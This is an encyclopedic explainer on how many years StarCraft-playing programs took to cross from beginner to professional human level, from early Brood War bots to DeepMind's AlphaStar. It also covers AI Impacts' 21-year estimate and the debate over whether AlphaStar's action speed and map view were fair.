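# How many years StarCraft programs took to go from amateur to Grandmaster level

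## StarCraft, its player ratings and the twenty-one-year estimate

StarCraft is a series of science-fiction strategy games that the American company Blizzard Entertainment began in 1998. People have played the games for prize money for more than twenty years, and for much of that time programmers have tried to write software that plays as well as people do. In October 2020 AI Impacts, a research group that studies how artificial intelligence is likely to develop, estimated that programs had taken about 21 years to go from the level of a beginner to that of a strong professional. The estimate depends on the dates when programs reached each level, and the evidence for the first date is much weaker than the evidence for the second.

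### The game

In the usual competitive match, two players start in different parts of a map, each with a small base and a few workers that gather minerals and gas. Players spend these on more workers, buildings, an army, or research that unlocks better weapons, and every purchase delays another. A new worker takes a while to gather as much as the player spent on it, while a soldier can fight at once but gathers nothing. A player who loses every building loses the match.

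StarCraft has no turns, and its clock advances in steps of 45 milliseconds whether or not anyone has given a command. A player therefore has to run the economy ("macro") and steer individual units in a fight ("micro") at the same time. Vinyals, Babuschkin and colleagues, in *Grandmaster level in StarCraft II using multi-agent reinforcement learning*, put the number of possible choices at each step at about 10²⁶. A typical match lasts around ten minutes and involves thousands of actions.

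A player also sees only the ground near friendly units and must send scouts to learn what the opponent is building. This makes gambling possible. An early attack can destroy an opponent who has spent everything on workers, but it can fail badly against one who prepared for it. DeepMind's *AlphaStar* (2019), which announced the laboratory's own StarCraft program, compares the game to rock-paper-scissors because no single strategy is best against all others.

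Each player commands one of three races. The Terrans are humans with tanks and guns, the Zerg are insect-like creatures that overwhelm opponents with numbers, and the Protoss field a few powerful units that take a lot of resources to build. The races share no units, and most professionals specialise in one race.

The name StarCraft covers two games. The first came out on 31 March 1998 and its expansion, Brood War, on 18 December that year; "Brood War" below means the first game and its expansion together. StarCraft II followed in July 2010. It kept the three races and the basic economy but changed many of the units, and a program written for one game cannot play the other without changes.

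### Programs that play it

Both games have a built-in AI opponent for people who want to play alone. In Brood War, this AI has information that the rules hide from human players, including what the other side is doing at any moment. Bots, by contrast, are programs that outsiders write to play the game, usually to enter in tournaments against other bots. AlphaStar, DeepMind's program for StarCraft II, learned by imitating recorded human games and then playing against many versions of itself.

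Programs and people interact with the game differently, which makes them hard to compare. A person uses a mouse and keyboard and sees one part of the map in detail through a movable window called the camera, with a small overview of the rest. The speed at which someone gives commands is usually measured in actions per minute (APM). Professionals average in the hundreds. According to DeepMind, most bots sustain thousands or even tens of thousands because they control every unit separately. Whether AlphaStar had an unfair advantage of this kind was disputed.

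### How players get a rating

StarCraft II's public online ladder pairs players of similar strength and gives each a match-making rating, or MMR, which rises with wins and falls with losses, much like an Elo rating in chess. Blizzard sorts players by MMR into seven leagues, from Bronze up to Grandmaster, which is limited to the top 200 players in a region. When DeepMind tested AlphaStar on the European server, about 90,000 people there had played enough to be placed in a league, so Grandmaster was roughly the top 0.2%.

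Blizzard supplied DeepMind with the probability model behind the ratings, and Vinyals and colleagues published it. For two players with long records it comes to this:

chance of winning ≈ Φ((own rating − opponent's rating) / 568)

Here Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, which turns any number into a probability. For example, 0 becomes 50% and 1 becomes about 84%. If a player leads an opponent by 300 points, dividing 300 by 568 gives 0.53, and Φ(0.53) is about 0.70, so that player should win about seven games in ten.

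The 568 comes from the expression 400 × √(2 + u² + v²), where u and v are the system's uncertainty about each player's rating. The expression equals 568 when both uncertainties are at their minimum of 0.1. When both are at their maximum of 1.0, it rises to 800, and the same 300-point lead gives only a 65% chance of winning. A lead in MMR also means less than the same lead in chess, where the standard Elo formula predicts that a player rated 300 points higher will win about 85% of the available points.

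DeepMind used the model to estimate a player's rating from results against opponents of known rating, by finding the rating that made those results most probable. Its researchers first tried the method on the 200 most recent matches of Dario "TLO" Wünsch, a professional, and got 6,334, compared with the ladder's average of 6,336 for him.

An MMR of 3,500 was enough at the time to put a player in the top 22%. TLO was rated some 2,800 points higher, about five times the divisor, so under the model the weaker player has roughly a one in three million chance of winning. That probability is too small to check by playing games, but a player better than three-quarters of the ladder still has essentially no hope against a professional. "Human level" in StarCraft covers the whole range between these two players and a good deal below it.

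### Why AI Impacts counts the years

The width of that range matters to a debate about how fast AI could pass human ability. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a prominent writer on AI risk, has argued that all humans, from the village idiot to Einstein, fall within a very narrow band on the scale of possible intelligence. If so, a machine that reached the bottom of the band would soon pass the top, and people would have little time to react. Researchers call this the question of takeoff speed, and AI Impacts (2020) lists among its key questions how fast AI is likely to develop near human level.

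One way to test the picture is to look at skills where machines have already gone from poor human play to the best. AI Impacts' *The range of human intelligence* collects several and finds that programs usually took decades. Slate Star Codex's *Where The Falling Einstein Meets The Rising Mouse* (2017) contrasts this finding, by Katja Grace of AI Impacts, with the impression of a sudden leap that DeepMind's Go program left when it beat a world champion in 2016.

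Grace has argued that people with similar brains need not perform similarly. In AXRP's *AI's Future and Impacts with Katja Grace* (2021), a podcast interview with Daniel Filan, she compared people to wheelbarrows, which may all have the same design but still differ greatly in how much they can carry because some have broken parts. This removes one reason to expect AI to cross the range of human ability quickly, but it gives no reason to expect a slow crossing, as AI Impacts concedes. If people would vary widely whatever the truth about intelligence, their variation is weak evidence about the pace of AI. Dated records of what programs could do are better evidence, which is why they are worth compiling.

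Most of the early cases were board games, and AI Impacts acknowledged that slow crossings might be less common elsewhere. Of the five entries that AI Impacts (2020) added that year, three were about board games, one was about image recognition, and one was about StarCraft. StarCraft has hidden information and no turns, so a slow crossing there would be some evidence that the pattern is not limited to games like chess.

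Throughout the series, AI Impacts uses calendar years as a rough measure of how hard it is to build a machine of a given level. The measure is rough because a year of hobbyists' evenings counts the same as a year of a large laboratory's work. In the interview, Filan raised another caution about the series, that skill at one game is only distantly related to the change that worries people, from AI that could not destroy humanity to AI that could. Grace said then that she hoped to think through what the cases show together once more of them were complete. AI Impacts' *Range of human performance*, the wiki page that gathers them, was still a stub in October 2022.

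### The estimate, step by step

Rick Korzekwa, a researcher at AI Impacts, wrote the StarCraft entry, *Time for AI to cross the human range in StarCraft* (2020). It ranks people and programs by their ability to beat one another directly, rather than by any broader measure of how well they play. This is the natural test for a competitive game, but a weak one when there are few matches. In a game that resembles rock-paper-scissors, a player can beat one opponent and still lose to someone that opponent beats.

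Korzekwa estimates that the first step, from the earliest attempt to beginner level, took about 0 years. He excludes the built-in AI of 1998 because it had access to hidden information. His impression, which he calls uncertain, is that ever since Brood War came out, it has been possible to write a program without such access that beats a person who recently learned the game. He bases this on private discussion with people who write tournament bots.

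No match or named program supports the start date. It is a judgment about what someone could have written in 1998, made by people whose tournaments came later. DeepMind dates the competitions from 2009, when a programming interface for Brood War appeared. The judgment is still plausible. Grace remarked on AXRP that the first programs for chess or draughts seem to have started out about as good as amateurs, perhaps because their authors, like any human novice, already understood the rules and could try a little. Even a crude script that kept building soldiers and sending them forward might well have beaten a newcomer to StarCraft, who is slow and easily distracted, but the evidence doesn't support a firmer claim.

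The 21-year estimate covers the second step, from beginner to high professional level. This step ends on 19 December 2018, when AlphaStar beat the Polish professional Grzegorz "MaNa" Komincz 5–0. Korzekwa says MaNa seems to have placed 13th in that year's championship circuit, citing Liquipedia's *2018 StarCraft II World Championship Series Circuit*. In that table the leader, Serral, has 14,090 points and the runner-up 3,270, so 13th place was far behind first. DeepMind counted MaNa among the ten strongest Protoss players.

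Korzekwa concludes that the result shows AlphaStar played at a broadly high professional level, but not that it was the stronger player in general. He adds that the comparison becomes less favourable to AlphaStar if it cannot give commands faster than a person can. Korzekwa (2019), *The unexpected difficulty of comparing AlphaStar to humans*, had examined the complaint about speed a year earlier. He does not use the Grandmaster rating that AlphaStar earned on the ladder in 2019 under tighter limits. The last row lists the time after MaNa's defeat as more than 2 years and ongoing, although only 22 months had passed when the entry appeared.

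### Checking the figure

The period from 31 March 1998 to 19 December 2018 is 20 years and just under 9 months, which rounds to 21. But Korzekwa's claim about beginners refers to the release of Brood War on 18 December 1998, 20 years and one day before MaNa's defeat. Subtracting the years in his table also gives 20. AI Impacts (2020) gives "about twenty years" in a one-line summary of the same entry, and Grace remembered the figure on AXRP as perhaps 20 before Filan supplied the 21. "About twenty" is the better wording because nobody can date the first beginner-level bot to within a year.

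A more serious problem is the label at the top of the range. Korzekwa writes that programs reached "high professional human level" in 2018, but the matching row of his table reads "Beginner to superhuman". A superhuman program can beat the best human players, and a win over MaNa doesn't establish that. If the table's label were right, 2018 would be too early an end date on this evidence, and 21 years would be a minimum. The label is most likely a mistake, and the wording may have come from AI Impacts' entries on chess, Go and draughts, which do run to superhuman level. The wiki copy of the entry by Korzekwa (2020), last updated in March 2021, still has the same row. The text deserves more trust than the table here because it gives reasons.

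The 21-year count also combines two games, so it doesn't describe either one alone. It starts with the beginner-level Brood War bots of 1998 and ends with AlphaStar, which played StarCraft II, a game that did not exist for the first twelve years of the span. Korzekwa names no program that reached professional level in Brood War. Combining the games is defensible because they require much the same skills and researchers treated them as a single challenge. But the end date depends a good deal on circumstances specific to StarCraft II. In 2016 and 2017, Blizzard and DeepMind worked together on programming tools for the game and released a very large collection of recorded games, and AlphaStar learned from such recordings.

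Finally, Korzekwa gives a single span for the whole range, with no date for when a program could first beat an ordinary player. In its own research prompt, which *AI Performance on Human Tasks* quotes, AI Impacts asks for two spans, one from the worst performance to average human skill and one from average skill to superhuman. The entry would be the same whether programs improved steadily for twenty years or stayed near the bottom for eighteen and then improved suddenly.

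## Matches between programs and people, 1998 to the present

Games between programs and people fill part of that gap, but only from 2010, the year after the programming interface for Brood War appeared. Churchill (2016) explains in *A History of Starcraft AI Competitions (and UAlbertaBot)* that the interface was unofficial and that its makers built it by reverse engineering the game.

### Hand-written bots

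In 2010 Ben Weber, a researcher at the University of California, Santa Cruz, ran the first competition for Brood War bots. More than two dozen teams entered its four tournaments, which ranged from small skirmishes to the complete game. Overmind, a Zerg bot from Berkeley, won the complete-game tournament. In a showcase match, =DoGo=, who had competed in the 2001 World Cyber Games, beat the best bots, according to *StarCraft AI Competition Results* (2010), a post by Weber's laboratory, the Expressive Intelligence Studio.

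The organiser, by his own account nowhere near professional level, then played the four winners. Expressive Intelligence Studio's *Man vs Bot* gives the scores. In small battles on flat ground, a bot called FreSCBot beat him with all three types of unit they tried. He won every battle on more complicated terrain, and in the complete game he beat Overmind 3–0, once with each race, though he had the advantage of having just watched it play a tournament. So the bots were already very good at controlling a handful of units, but a strong amateur could beat the best of them at the complete game.

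Weber's group also had its own bot, EISBot, which played on the International Cyber Cup (ICCup), an online ladder for competitive Brood War players. *EISBot Shows Potential Versus Human Players* (Expressive Intelligence Studio, 2010) reports that an early version, which relied on a single quick attack, won just over 30% of 40 games. A later version could switch plans when its scouts found something unexpected. *Applying Goal-Driven Autonomy to StarCraft* (Weber, Mateas and Jhala, 2010) reports that this version won 73% of 300 games against the built-in AI and 37 of 100 against people on the ladder. It broke even with Zerg players, at 19–19, and lost more than two-thirds of its games against the other two races. It finished with 1,182 points, ranked 33,639th out of 65,646, ahead of 48% of the ladder.

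That rank is the closest thing in the early record to a date when programs reached average human play, but it probably overstates EISBot's skill. Every account started with 1,000 points, and EISBot gained 182 while losing 63 of 100 games. Either its opponents had much higher ratings, or the system gave more points for a win than it took away for a loss, in which case playing a lot of games would lift an account above many others. EISBot also played every game on one map, which lacked the ramps it handled badly. On the other hand, people who joined a competitive ladder were presumably better than most people who owned the game, and EISBot was not the strongest bot. In Memorial University's table of the 2011 competition, it won 61% of its games, while the winner, Skynet, won 89%.

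*Building human-level AI for real-time strategy games* (Weber, Mateas and Jhala, 2011) describes a test in which EISBot played about 250 ladder games after the 2010 competition. But one bot's results on one ladder can't show whether bots in general were getting better against people.

### Forty-five people against eighteen bots

Kim, Kim and colleagues (2018), in *Performance Evaluation Gaps in a Real-Time Strategy Game*, tested 18 bots against 15 novices, 15 medium players and 15 experts. The bots were the top three from each year's competition between 2011 and 2015, plus the three that came fourth to sixth in 2015. Each person played one game against each of six bots, and each bot played five games against each group, for a total of 270 games.

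The grouping was fairly rough. Players who won at least 70% of their online games counted as experts and those who won half or fewer as novices, but only 12 of the 45 players had online records. The researchers had 29 others each play one game against a semi-professional, who judged their level. Most of the novices had played 100 to 300 games of StarCraft, and most of the medium players and experts had played more than 500.

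People won 237 of the 270 games. The novices lost 25 of their 90 games (28%), the medium players lost 7 of 90, and the experts lost 1 of 90.

The researchers also ran a tournament of 9,450 games among 15 of the bots. On average, a bot won 74% of its games against bots from earlier years and 25% against bots from later years. IceBot, the best of the 2014 entries, won 87% of its games against other 2014 bots but only 27% against bots from 2015.

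The people who played the bots saw hardly any of this improvement. After each game they rated the bot from 1 to 5 on its decisions, its unit control, several other skills and its overall performance. The overall ratings did not rise over the years and had almost no correlation (0.05) with the bots' tournament results. The Skynet bots from 2011 to 2013 got some of the best ratings, although the two that could enter the tournament did very poorly there. At the end of the session, 25 of the 45 people put the current bots at level 2 on a scale from 1 (novice) to 5 (professional).

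Kim and colleagues conclude that there had been little progress from a human standpoint. People's marks reflect how well they thought a bot played, while the scores show whether it won. Humans lost 15 of 90 games (17%) against the 2015 bots and 18 of 180 (10%) against the older ones. The difference could easily be chance, but it points towards improvement.

The experts' comments suggest why a bot could get better at beating bots and still not impress people. Many bots stuck to their original plan even after scouting what the opponent was building. They also backed away from fights that would lose them a few units, even when holding the ground was worth much more. A bot with one well-executed attack can do well against opponents that don't adapt, and most bots in a tournament didn't adapt.

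The experiment doesn't contradict the 1998 date for beginner level. By a beginner, Korzekwa meant someone who had only recently learned the game, while most of Kim's novices had played at least a hundred times. A bot could lose nearly three-quarters of its games to them and still beat a real newcomer. But the date depends heavily on how "beginner" is defined. If it meant a player like Kim's novices, and reaching that level meant winning half the games, then the leading bots of 2011 to 2015 had not reached it as a group. Progress from that level to AlphaStar's win over MaNa would then have taken roughly three to seven years instead of 21.

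These novices may have been unusually good. The study was led from Seoul, where people in their twenties had grown up when the game was hugely popular. This would help explain why bots better than EISBot lost to them so often, when EISBot itself had reached the middle of a competitive ladder. The two win rates, 37% on the ladder and 28% against the novices, are also much closer than one would expect from the labels.

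At the end of October 2017, Song Byung-gu, a former World Cyber Games champion, played four bots at Sejong University in Seoul and beat them all in a total of 27 minutes. *Humans Are Still Better Than AI at StarCraft—for Now* (Kim and Lee, 2017) called it the first contest between AI systems and professional players, although =DoGo= had played a similar match seven years earlier. The BBC's *Human trounces AI bots at StarCraft video game* reported that one of the bots gave 19,000 commands a minute, compared with a maximum of about 600 for top players.

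Sejong's own MJ bot lasted longest, at about ten minutes. Its team leader told Lee (2017, *AI still has long way to go*) that it had already lost most of its practice games against 20 people. Song found the bots' style of play "structured and stereotyped", but thought people might start losing within three to four years if large technology companies put more staff on the problem.

In 2018 a hand-coded bot from Samsung won the main StarCraft bot competition, ahead of entries that used more machine learning. MIT Technology Review's *An old fashioned AI has won a Starcraft shootout* quotes David Churchill, who ran the competition, as saying that bots could beat some amateurs but weren't "even close" to the experts.

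### AlphaStar's ten wins

In StarCraft II, Song's forecast came true in under 14 months. AlphaStar played five games against TLO and five against MaNa in December 2018 and won all ten. DeepMind made the results public on 24 January 2019, and Newcomb (2019) reported them the same day. Newcomb also reported the only game a professional won, which MaNa played later against a prototype.

AlphaStar's wins over TLO are weaker evidence than its wins over MaNa, because TLO did not play the race he uses professionally. If MaNa and AlphaStar had been evenly matched, AlphaStar would have won all five games only one time in 32, so MaNa was probably not the stronger player under those conditions. Five games are too few to show how large the gap was. A program with a 55% chance of winning each game would still win five in a row about one time in twenty.

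The program could play only one map and one match-up, Protoss against Protoss. Its speed and view of the map were less restricted than those of the version DeepMind tested the following summer.

### The blind ladder test

For the second test, DeepMind put AlphaStar on StarCraft II's European ladder, where it had to play as and against all three races. In July 2019 players received a notice that they could opt in to playing it, and most did. AlphaStar used anonymous accounts, so opponents did not know when they were facing it, and it had no information about their identities. The ladder's usual system chose the opponents and maps. AlphaStar played on only four maps, because Blizzard had changed the pool of seven a few weeks earlier and DeepMind preferred not to retrain the program. This was a small concession, since people may also exclude up to three maps.

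Vinyals and colleagues tested three stages of the program. The first had only learned to imitate recorded human games. It played 30 games with each race and averaged a rating of 3,699, above 84% of players. The second had trained for another 27 days against versions of itself and reached the top 0.5%, but the test ended early because people had noticed the program. Three accounts had played exactly the same number of games over the same period, according to Scientific American's *AI Beats Top Human Players at Strategy Game StarCraft II*, and recordings of their games showed actions that would be extremely difficult for a person.

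The final version had trained for 44 days. DeepMind spread its games over several accounts to make it harder to spot, and it played 30 with each race, starting from the level of the second version. It won 61 of the 90. The rating formula turns its results into these chances of winning a single game against TLO, whose average rating was 6,336:

| AlphaStar's race | Rating | Chance of beating TLO |
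|---|---|---|
| Protoss | 6,275 | 46% |
| Terran | 6,048 | 31% |
| Zerg | 5,835 | 19% |

All three of AlphaStar's ratings were in Grandmaster and above 99.8% of ranked players. Fortune's *Artificial intelligence can now beat nearly everyone at video game Starcraft 2* (2019) describes this as being able to defeat 99.8% of people, which slightly overstates the result, because a player rated just below AlphaStar would have had an almost even chance against it.

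The four-digit ratings are also imprecise. Even with perfectly matched opponents, 30 games would leave a standard error of about 130 points under the formula, so the true rating could easily have been 250 points higher or lower. It is therefore impossible to say whether AlphaStar's Protoss was better or worse than TLO, though its Zerg was almost certainly worse.

Some players were stronger than TLO. AlphaStar ranked, on average across the three races, within the top 0.15% of about 90,000 players, so up to about 135 people on one region's server could have ranked above it. Scientific American noted that AlphaStar, unlike programs in chess and Go, had not beaten the world's best player.

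AI Impacts' estimated end date would move by less than a year if we rejected the December 2018 matches because of their conditions and instead required a professional-level rating under the stricter ladder conditions. AlphaStar had such a rating, at least with Protoss, by the time DeepMind published its results in October 2019.

### Playing the same opponent again

The test was designed to measure AlphaStar's strength against opponents who were not preparing for it. Vinyals and colleagues say that it does not directly measure how well the program would withstand repeated play, in which people could look for a weakness and keep using it. Professionals normally know who they will face and can study that player's past games.

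Repeated play has exposed weaknesses in bots before. Overmind won the 2010 competition, but its team did not enter it the next year because it had proved very vulnerable to early attacks. Churchill writes that any of the three races could beat it this way.

*StarCraft AI Competitions, Bots and Tournament Manager Software*, by Čertický, Churchill and colleagues, describes a milder case from the 2017 competition. A bot called Iron led for most of the 110 rounds, but it learned nothing from one round to the next. Two rivals overtook it near round 85. Both chose their strategies based on what had worked before against the same opponent.

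DeepMind checked for such weaknesses, but only with other programs. It trained separate agents to follow 17 strategies, such as an early attack with defensive cannons, and found that AlphaStar did better against them as it trained. This is good evidence that AlphaStar could cope with those strategies, but a person who had watched fifty of its games might well have thought of one that DeepMind hadn't tested.

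Churchill told Scientific American that AlphaStar was the strongest system yet for any StarCraft game, but that it was vulnerable to strategies it had not seen before and "not yet even close to playing at a world champion level". In the same article, Jon Dodge, an AI researcher at Oregon State University, called it "essentially superhuman". The ratings support Churchill on AlphaStar's level of play, since a superhuman player would not be an underdog against TLO with all three races.

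The professional player Diego "Kelazhur" Schwimer called AlphaStar's play "unimaginably unusual" and said it made him wonder how much of the game professionals had really explored, according to the encyclopedia article *AlphaStar (software)*. TLO, another professional, thought that AlphaStar's control was excellent but did not feel superhuman, and that the program was better than people in some ways and worse in others. Neither was a neutral observer, since Kelazhur had advised DeepMind and TLO had co-written its paper.

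### Brood War since AlphaStar

In *What follows AlphaStar for Academic AI Researchers?* (January 2019), Weber reviewed progress on the challenge he had set ten years earlier, to build a professional-level bot for the first StarCraft. He wrote that bots had climbed into the higher ranks of the ladder but were still far below professionals. Vinyals and colleagues made a stronger claim that year, writing that no StarCraft bot before AlphaStar had beaten even high-level casual players. This is slightly too strong if it refers to single games, because one of Kim's experts did lose to a bot.

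The main Brood War competition has been held every year since. It had 28 entrants in 2017 and 11 in October 2025, according to the *tournament history* of one bot that still takes part. But its bots play only each other, and Kim and colleagues found that a bot's record against other bots poorly predicted what people thought of its play.

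## Whether AlphaStar's speed and view of the map were fair

The version of AlphaStar that beat TLO and MaNa in December 2018 could give commands in very fast bursts and follow everything its units saw across the map at once. Many players thought these advantages had decided the matches. If they were right, it is doubtful that StarCraft programs reached professional level in December 2018.

When DeepMind announced the results, it concluded that AlphaStar had won through better decisions, not faster clicking, quicker reactions or a wider view of the map. It gave average speeds of 277 actions per minute for AlphaStar, 390 for MaNa and 678 for TLO, and an average delay of 350 milliseconds between AlphaStar observing something and acting on it. Five days later, DeepMind clarified that TLO's keyboard settings had inflated his figure and that AlphaStar's bursts of effective actions had sometimes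 been faster than either player's.

### Speed

The second game against MaNa shows why averages are misleading. Korzekwa found from the recording that AlphaStar averaged 180 APM and MaNa 270, and that in their fastest five seconds AlphaStar reached 495 and MaNa 615. But MaNa's peak came early in the game, when he was switching back and forth between his workers and his main building without giving either an order, perhaps to warm up his fingers. AlphaStar's peak came in the battle that probably won it the game, when it was steering units around dangerous spots, concentrating fire on the most vulnerable enemies and lifting others off the ground to disable them, while still giving a few orders at its base.

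Pointless key presses can raise any player's actions per minute (APM). Korzekwa, who says he is not very good at the game, played the built-in AI once normally and once with as many useless commands as he could add. His average rose from 50 APM to 130, and he did about equally well in both games.

Korzekwa measured how fast people act during fights using 15 recorded tournament games involving professionals whom players on Reddit had named as exceptionally fast. For each player, he noted the three fastest five-second stretches and two to four more from battles. Peaks outside combat often reached 550 to 600 actions per minute (APM), while those in combat were mostly between 200 and 350. Some combat peaks were higher, but those players were also ordering new units or clicking repeatedly, and he could not confidently say that anyone had exceeded 400 to 450 APM on fighting alone. One player won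 with a combat peak of only 215 APM.

In every game it won against MaNa, AlphaStar peaked at nearly 500 actions per minute or more over five seconds of combat. Korzekwa found 14 stretches of fighting in which it averaged over 400 and six in which it averaged over 500, with no wasted clicks. He concluded that its speed substantially influenced the match and was probably the main reason it won.

The study has weaknesses, most of which Korzekwa lists himself. He is not an expert, and he judged by eye whether a player was mainly fighting. His sample was small, and the choice of five seconds was somewhat arbitrary. His software could also misplace events by a few seconds, which is a large error in a five-second measurement. Still, the same error would have affected AlphaStar's figures, and looking for fast players should have raised the human figures. The gap is probably real, though its size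 is uncertain.

Five-second averages can also hide shorter bursts. Irpan, a machine-learning specialist who used to follow professional StarCraft, wrote that DeepMind had limited AlphaStar to 600 actions per minute (APM) over five seconds, 400 over 15 seconds and 300 over a minute. The five-second limit allows 50 commands, and a program that gave all 50 in the first two seconds would be playing at 1,500 APM during that time. Viewers saw figures of 900 and even 1,500 during the matches, though the game's counter can count one AlphaStar command as several.

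These bursts affected which armies could win. Stalkers are mobile Protoss soldiers that can jump short distances, and they normally lose to Immortals, which are slower and much tougher. In the fourth game, AlphaStar attacked MaNa's army with three groups of Stalkers at once, pulled each group back before it took too much damage, and eventually destroyed all his Immortals. Irpan suspected that using so many Stalkers might only work with superhuman control. He thought people were angry because DeepMind had broken an implicit promise that the games would look human, and that nobody would have expected this if DeepMind had let AlphaStar play at thousands of APM and said so.

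Another critic, Aleksi Pietikäinen, thought that DeepMind had tried to slow AlphaStar down and failed. According to Boing Boing's summary, his explanation was that AlphaStar had picked up the habit of pointless clicking from recordings of human players and could not unlearn it, so under a strict limit it would have wasted much of its allowance on useless commands. This was a reasonable guess in January 2019, but DeepMind later cut the allowance by more than half and AlphaStar still reached Grandmaster level.

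It can also be argued that clicking speed was never what limited human players. MaNa reached 615 APM when his choices didn't matter, but in a battle he had to work out which order to give to which unit. Doing that quickly is a large part of what separates a professional from an amateur. On this view, a program that does it faster is better at StarCraft. Irpan similarly points out that earlier bots had used thousands of APM and were still nowhere near professional level, so speed helps little without good decisions about when to advance and when to retreat.

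This defence is weakest on aim. Switching between two keys requires none, but selecting one damaged Stalker in a moving crowd takes an accurate mouse movement, which AlphaStar never had to make. Korzekwa gives the example of Serral, then the top player, who once made about 100 actions in ten seconds, around a third of them by holding down a key to order the same units again and again. So a human peak of 600 APM doesn't show that the player could have given 500 precise commands a minute in a fight, even with someone else choosing them. Both aim and decision speed probably helped AlphaStar, and recordings of the games aren't enough to separate their effects.

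### The camera and the lost rematch

In December, AlphaStar viewed the map as if through a camera zoomed all the way out. It could not see through the fog that hides distant enemies, but it did not need commands to look around or to select a unit and check its health. This made it much easier to fight in several places at once.

Receiving the game as data also made some tricks less effective against AlphaStar. For example, a careful player can notice Dark Templars, which are invisible Protoss fighters, only as a faint shimmer on the screen, but AlphaStar received their type and position directly. Irpan describes a game in which AlphaStar started building detectors as soon as MaNa's Dark Templars came within range.

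DeepMind replied that AlphaStar switched its attention between parts of the map about 30 times a minute, much like the two professionals. But that rate is based on where AlphaStar was giving commands, and a player who can see the whole map can notice an attack in one place while giving commands in another.

For the live rematch in January 2019, DeepMind used a new version of AlphaStar that had to move a camera and saw about one screen of detail at a time. MaNa won. According to *AlphaStar AI goes 10-1 against human pros in demonstration* (2019), he scouted carefully and beat massed Stalkers with a large army of Immortals. He also kept flying a transport with a few units to the edge of AlphaStar's base, and AlphaStar kept marching its army back to meet it, which gave him time to build.

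Rock Paper Shotgun's *Google DeepMind AI beats StarCraft 2 pros 10-1* concluded that AlphaStar lost as soon as it no longer had one of its superhuman advantages. Korzekwa considers this explanation and two others. One is that the new version had trained for only seven days, half as long as the agents that beat MaNa in December. The other is that AlphaStar may have had weaknesses all along that any skilled person could find within a few games, and MaNa found one in his sixth game.

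Korzekwa thinks the camera and the short training most likely explain the camera version's loss. That version seemed worse at handling events on opposite sides of the map and less willing to split its army. He also notes that it had trained only as long as the agents that beat TLO, which lost 94% of their games against the agents that beat MaNa.

DeepMind's internal ratings count against both explanations. They put the camera version above 7,000 MMR, well above both professionals and almost level with a whole-map version trained alongside it. If the ratings were right, neither the camera nor the short training had made it too weak to beat MaNa. But they came from games against other versions of AlphaStar, which may never have tried anything like MaNa's transport trick. AlphaStar also responded to the transport each time, so it had evidently detected it but handled it badly. One game can't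 settle this, but weaknesses that the internal games didn't expose deserve more weight than Korzekwa gives them. He himself noticed similar mistakes in ladder games that people thought AlphaStar had played, such as trapping itself in its base with its own buildings.

### The limits for the ladder test

For the version that played on the ladder in summer 2019, DeepMind worked out new limits with professional players and Blizzard. Vinyals and colleagues acknowledge that there is no generally accepted definition of fairness for such matches.

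The new rule allowed 22 non-duplicate actions in any five seconds, compared with 50 in December. The new limit works out to 264 a minute, but that isn't directly comparable with the game's APM count. According to DeepMind, one of these actions can include selecting units, choosing an ability and picking a target, which the game counts as up to three actions. But moving the camera also used up an action, and the game doesn't count camera moves.

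The camera covered a small rectangle of the map. Outside it, AlphaStar received the positions of visible enemy units but not their type or health, and it could not take some actions there, such as placing a building.

Two delays also slowed AlphaStar's reactions. It took about 110 milliseconds to turn an observation into an action, and each time it acted, it chose how long to wait before looking again, on average 370 milliseconds. An event at a random moment during a wait of that length would go unseen for about half of it on average, so a typical response took around 300 milliseconds, or somewhat more because events are more likely to fall in long waits. If something happened just before AlphaStar looked, it could respond in little more than a tenth of a second, faster than people can.

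AlphaStar still had some advantages over human players. It received a list of units and their properties instead of an image. The list included facts that people have to remember or infer, such as an enemy's armour upgrades, how soon a unit could fire again, and whether units were hidden behind others. AlphaStar could also select any group of its units wherever they were. It could pick targets more accurately than a person outside the camera view, but less accurately inside it. Vinyals and colleagues say that it did not seem to exploit these selecting and targeting abilities, because it had learned from human games.

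They also published the speeds of AlphaStar and human players on the ladder. The table gives effective actions per minute, StarCraft II's own measure, which is meant to leave out redundant commands. The "peak" columns give the speed that each side exceeded only 0.1% of the time.

| Race | AlphaStar, average | People, average | AlphaStar, peak | People, peak |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Terran | 183 | 174 | 487 | 671 |
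| Protoss | 187 | 165 | 503 | 739 |
| Zerg | 211 | 205 | 655 | 1,259 |

Human players averaged more actions per minute (APM) than AlphaStar with all three races (234 to 205 with Protoss, for example). But AlphaStar averaged slightly more effective actions per minute, because it wasted fewer actions.

People had much higher peaks than AlphaStar on either measure, but this is weaker evidence of fairness than it seems. The highest human figure for Zerg was 4,166 effective actions a minute, or 69 a second. Nobody makes 69 separate choices in a second, so the measure evidently still counts commands from held-down keys. The figures also don't separate fighting from the rest of the game, which was the problem with the December averages. The best evidence on AlphaStar's speed in fights is Korzekwa's quick look at suspected AlphaStar games from the ladder, where he found five-second peaks of no more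 than 380 APM, none of them in combat.

### What the limits cost AlphaStar

Vinyals and colleagues also trained smaller-scale versions of AlphaStar under different action limits and rated them in games against a fixed set of other AlphaStar agents. On this scale, a program that never acts is rated 0, and the game's built-in "Elite" AI is rated 603.

| Limit, compared with the ladder version | Actions per five seconds | Rating |
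|---|---|---|
| 10% | 2.2 | 1,145 |
| 25% | 5.5 | 1,419 |
| 50% | 11 | 1,536 |
| 100% | 22 | 1,540 |
| 200% | 44 | 1,411 |
| No limit | – | 1,392 |

Halving the action limit made almost no difference, so AlphaStar's strength on the ladder probably did not depend on using its full allowance. Even at 10% of the limit, or about 26 actions a minute, it would win at least roughly four out of five games against the Elite AI, which DeepMind had rated at about the level of a human Gold league player. A program can therefore play well above Gold level at a very low speed if it chooses good commands.

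Looser limits made AlphaStar weaker, which surprised the researchers. They suggest that it spent more of its training refining its control of units and less learning a variety of strategies. TLO made a similar point in Rock Paper Shotgun's *We spoke to Google about their AI that can play at StarCraft*. He said that before DeepMind introduced the limits, AlphaStar's style was "a little bit degenerate" and often relied on one type of unit and one perfectly executed attack. Its play became more varied soon afterward.

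The limit of 44 actions is close to the 50 that AlphaStar had in December, so this result somewhat supports DeepMind's original claim that speed was not the main reason it won. But the experiment used one map, only Protoss players and much less training than the full version had. The opponents were also programs with excellent control of their own units, and MaNa may have found fast Stalkers much harder to deal with than they did.

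The test of the camera was more limited. Agents that had only learned to imitate people won 96% of their games against the Elite AI without a camera and 87% with one. They lost about three times as often with the camera, but the test didn't measure how much the camera weakened a fully trained AlphaStar against a professional.

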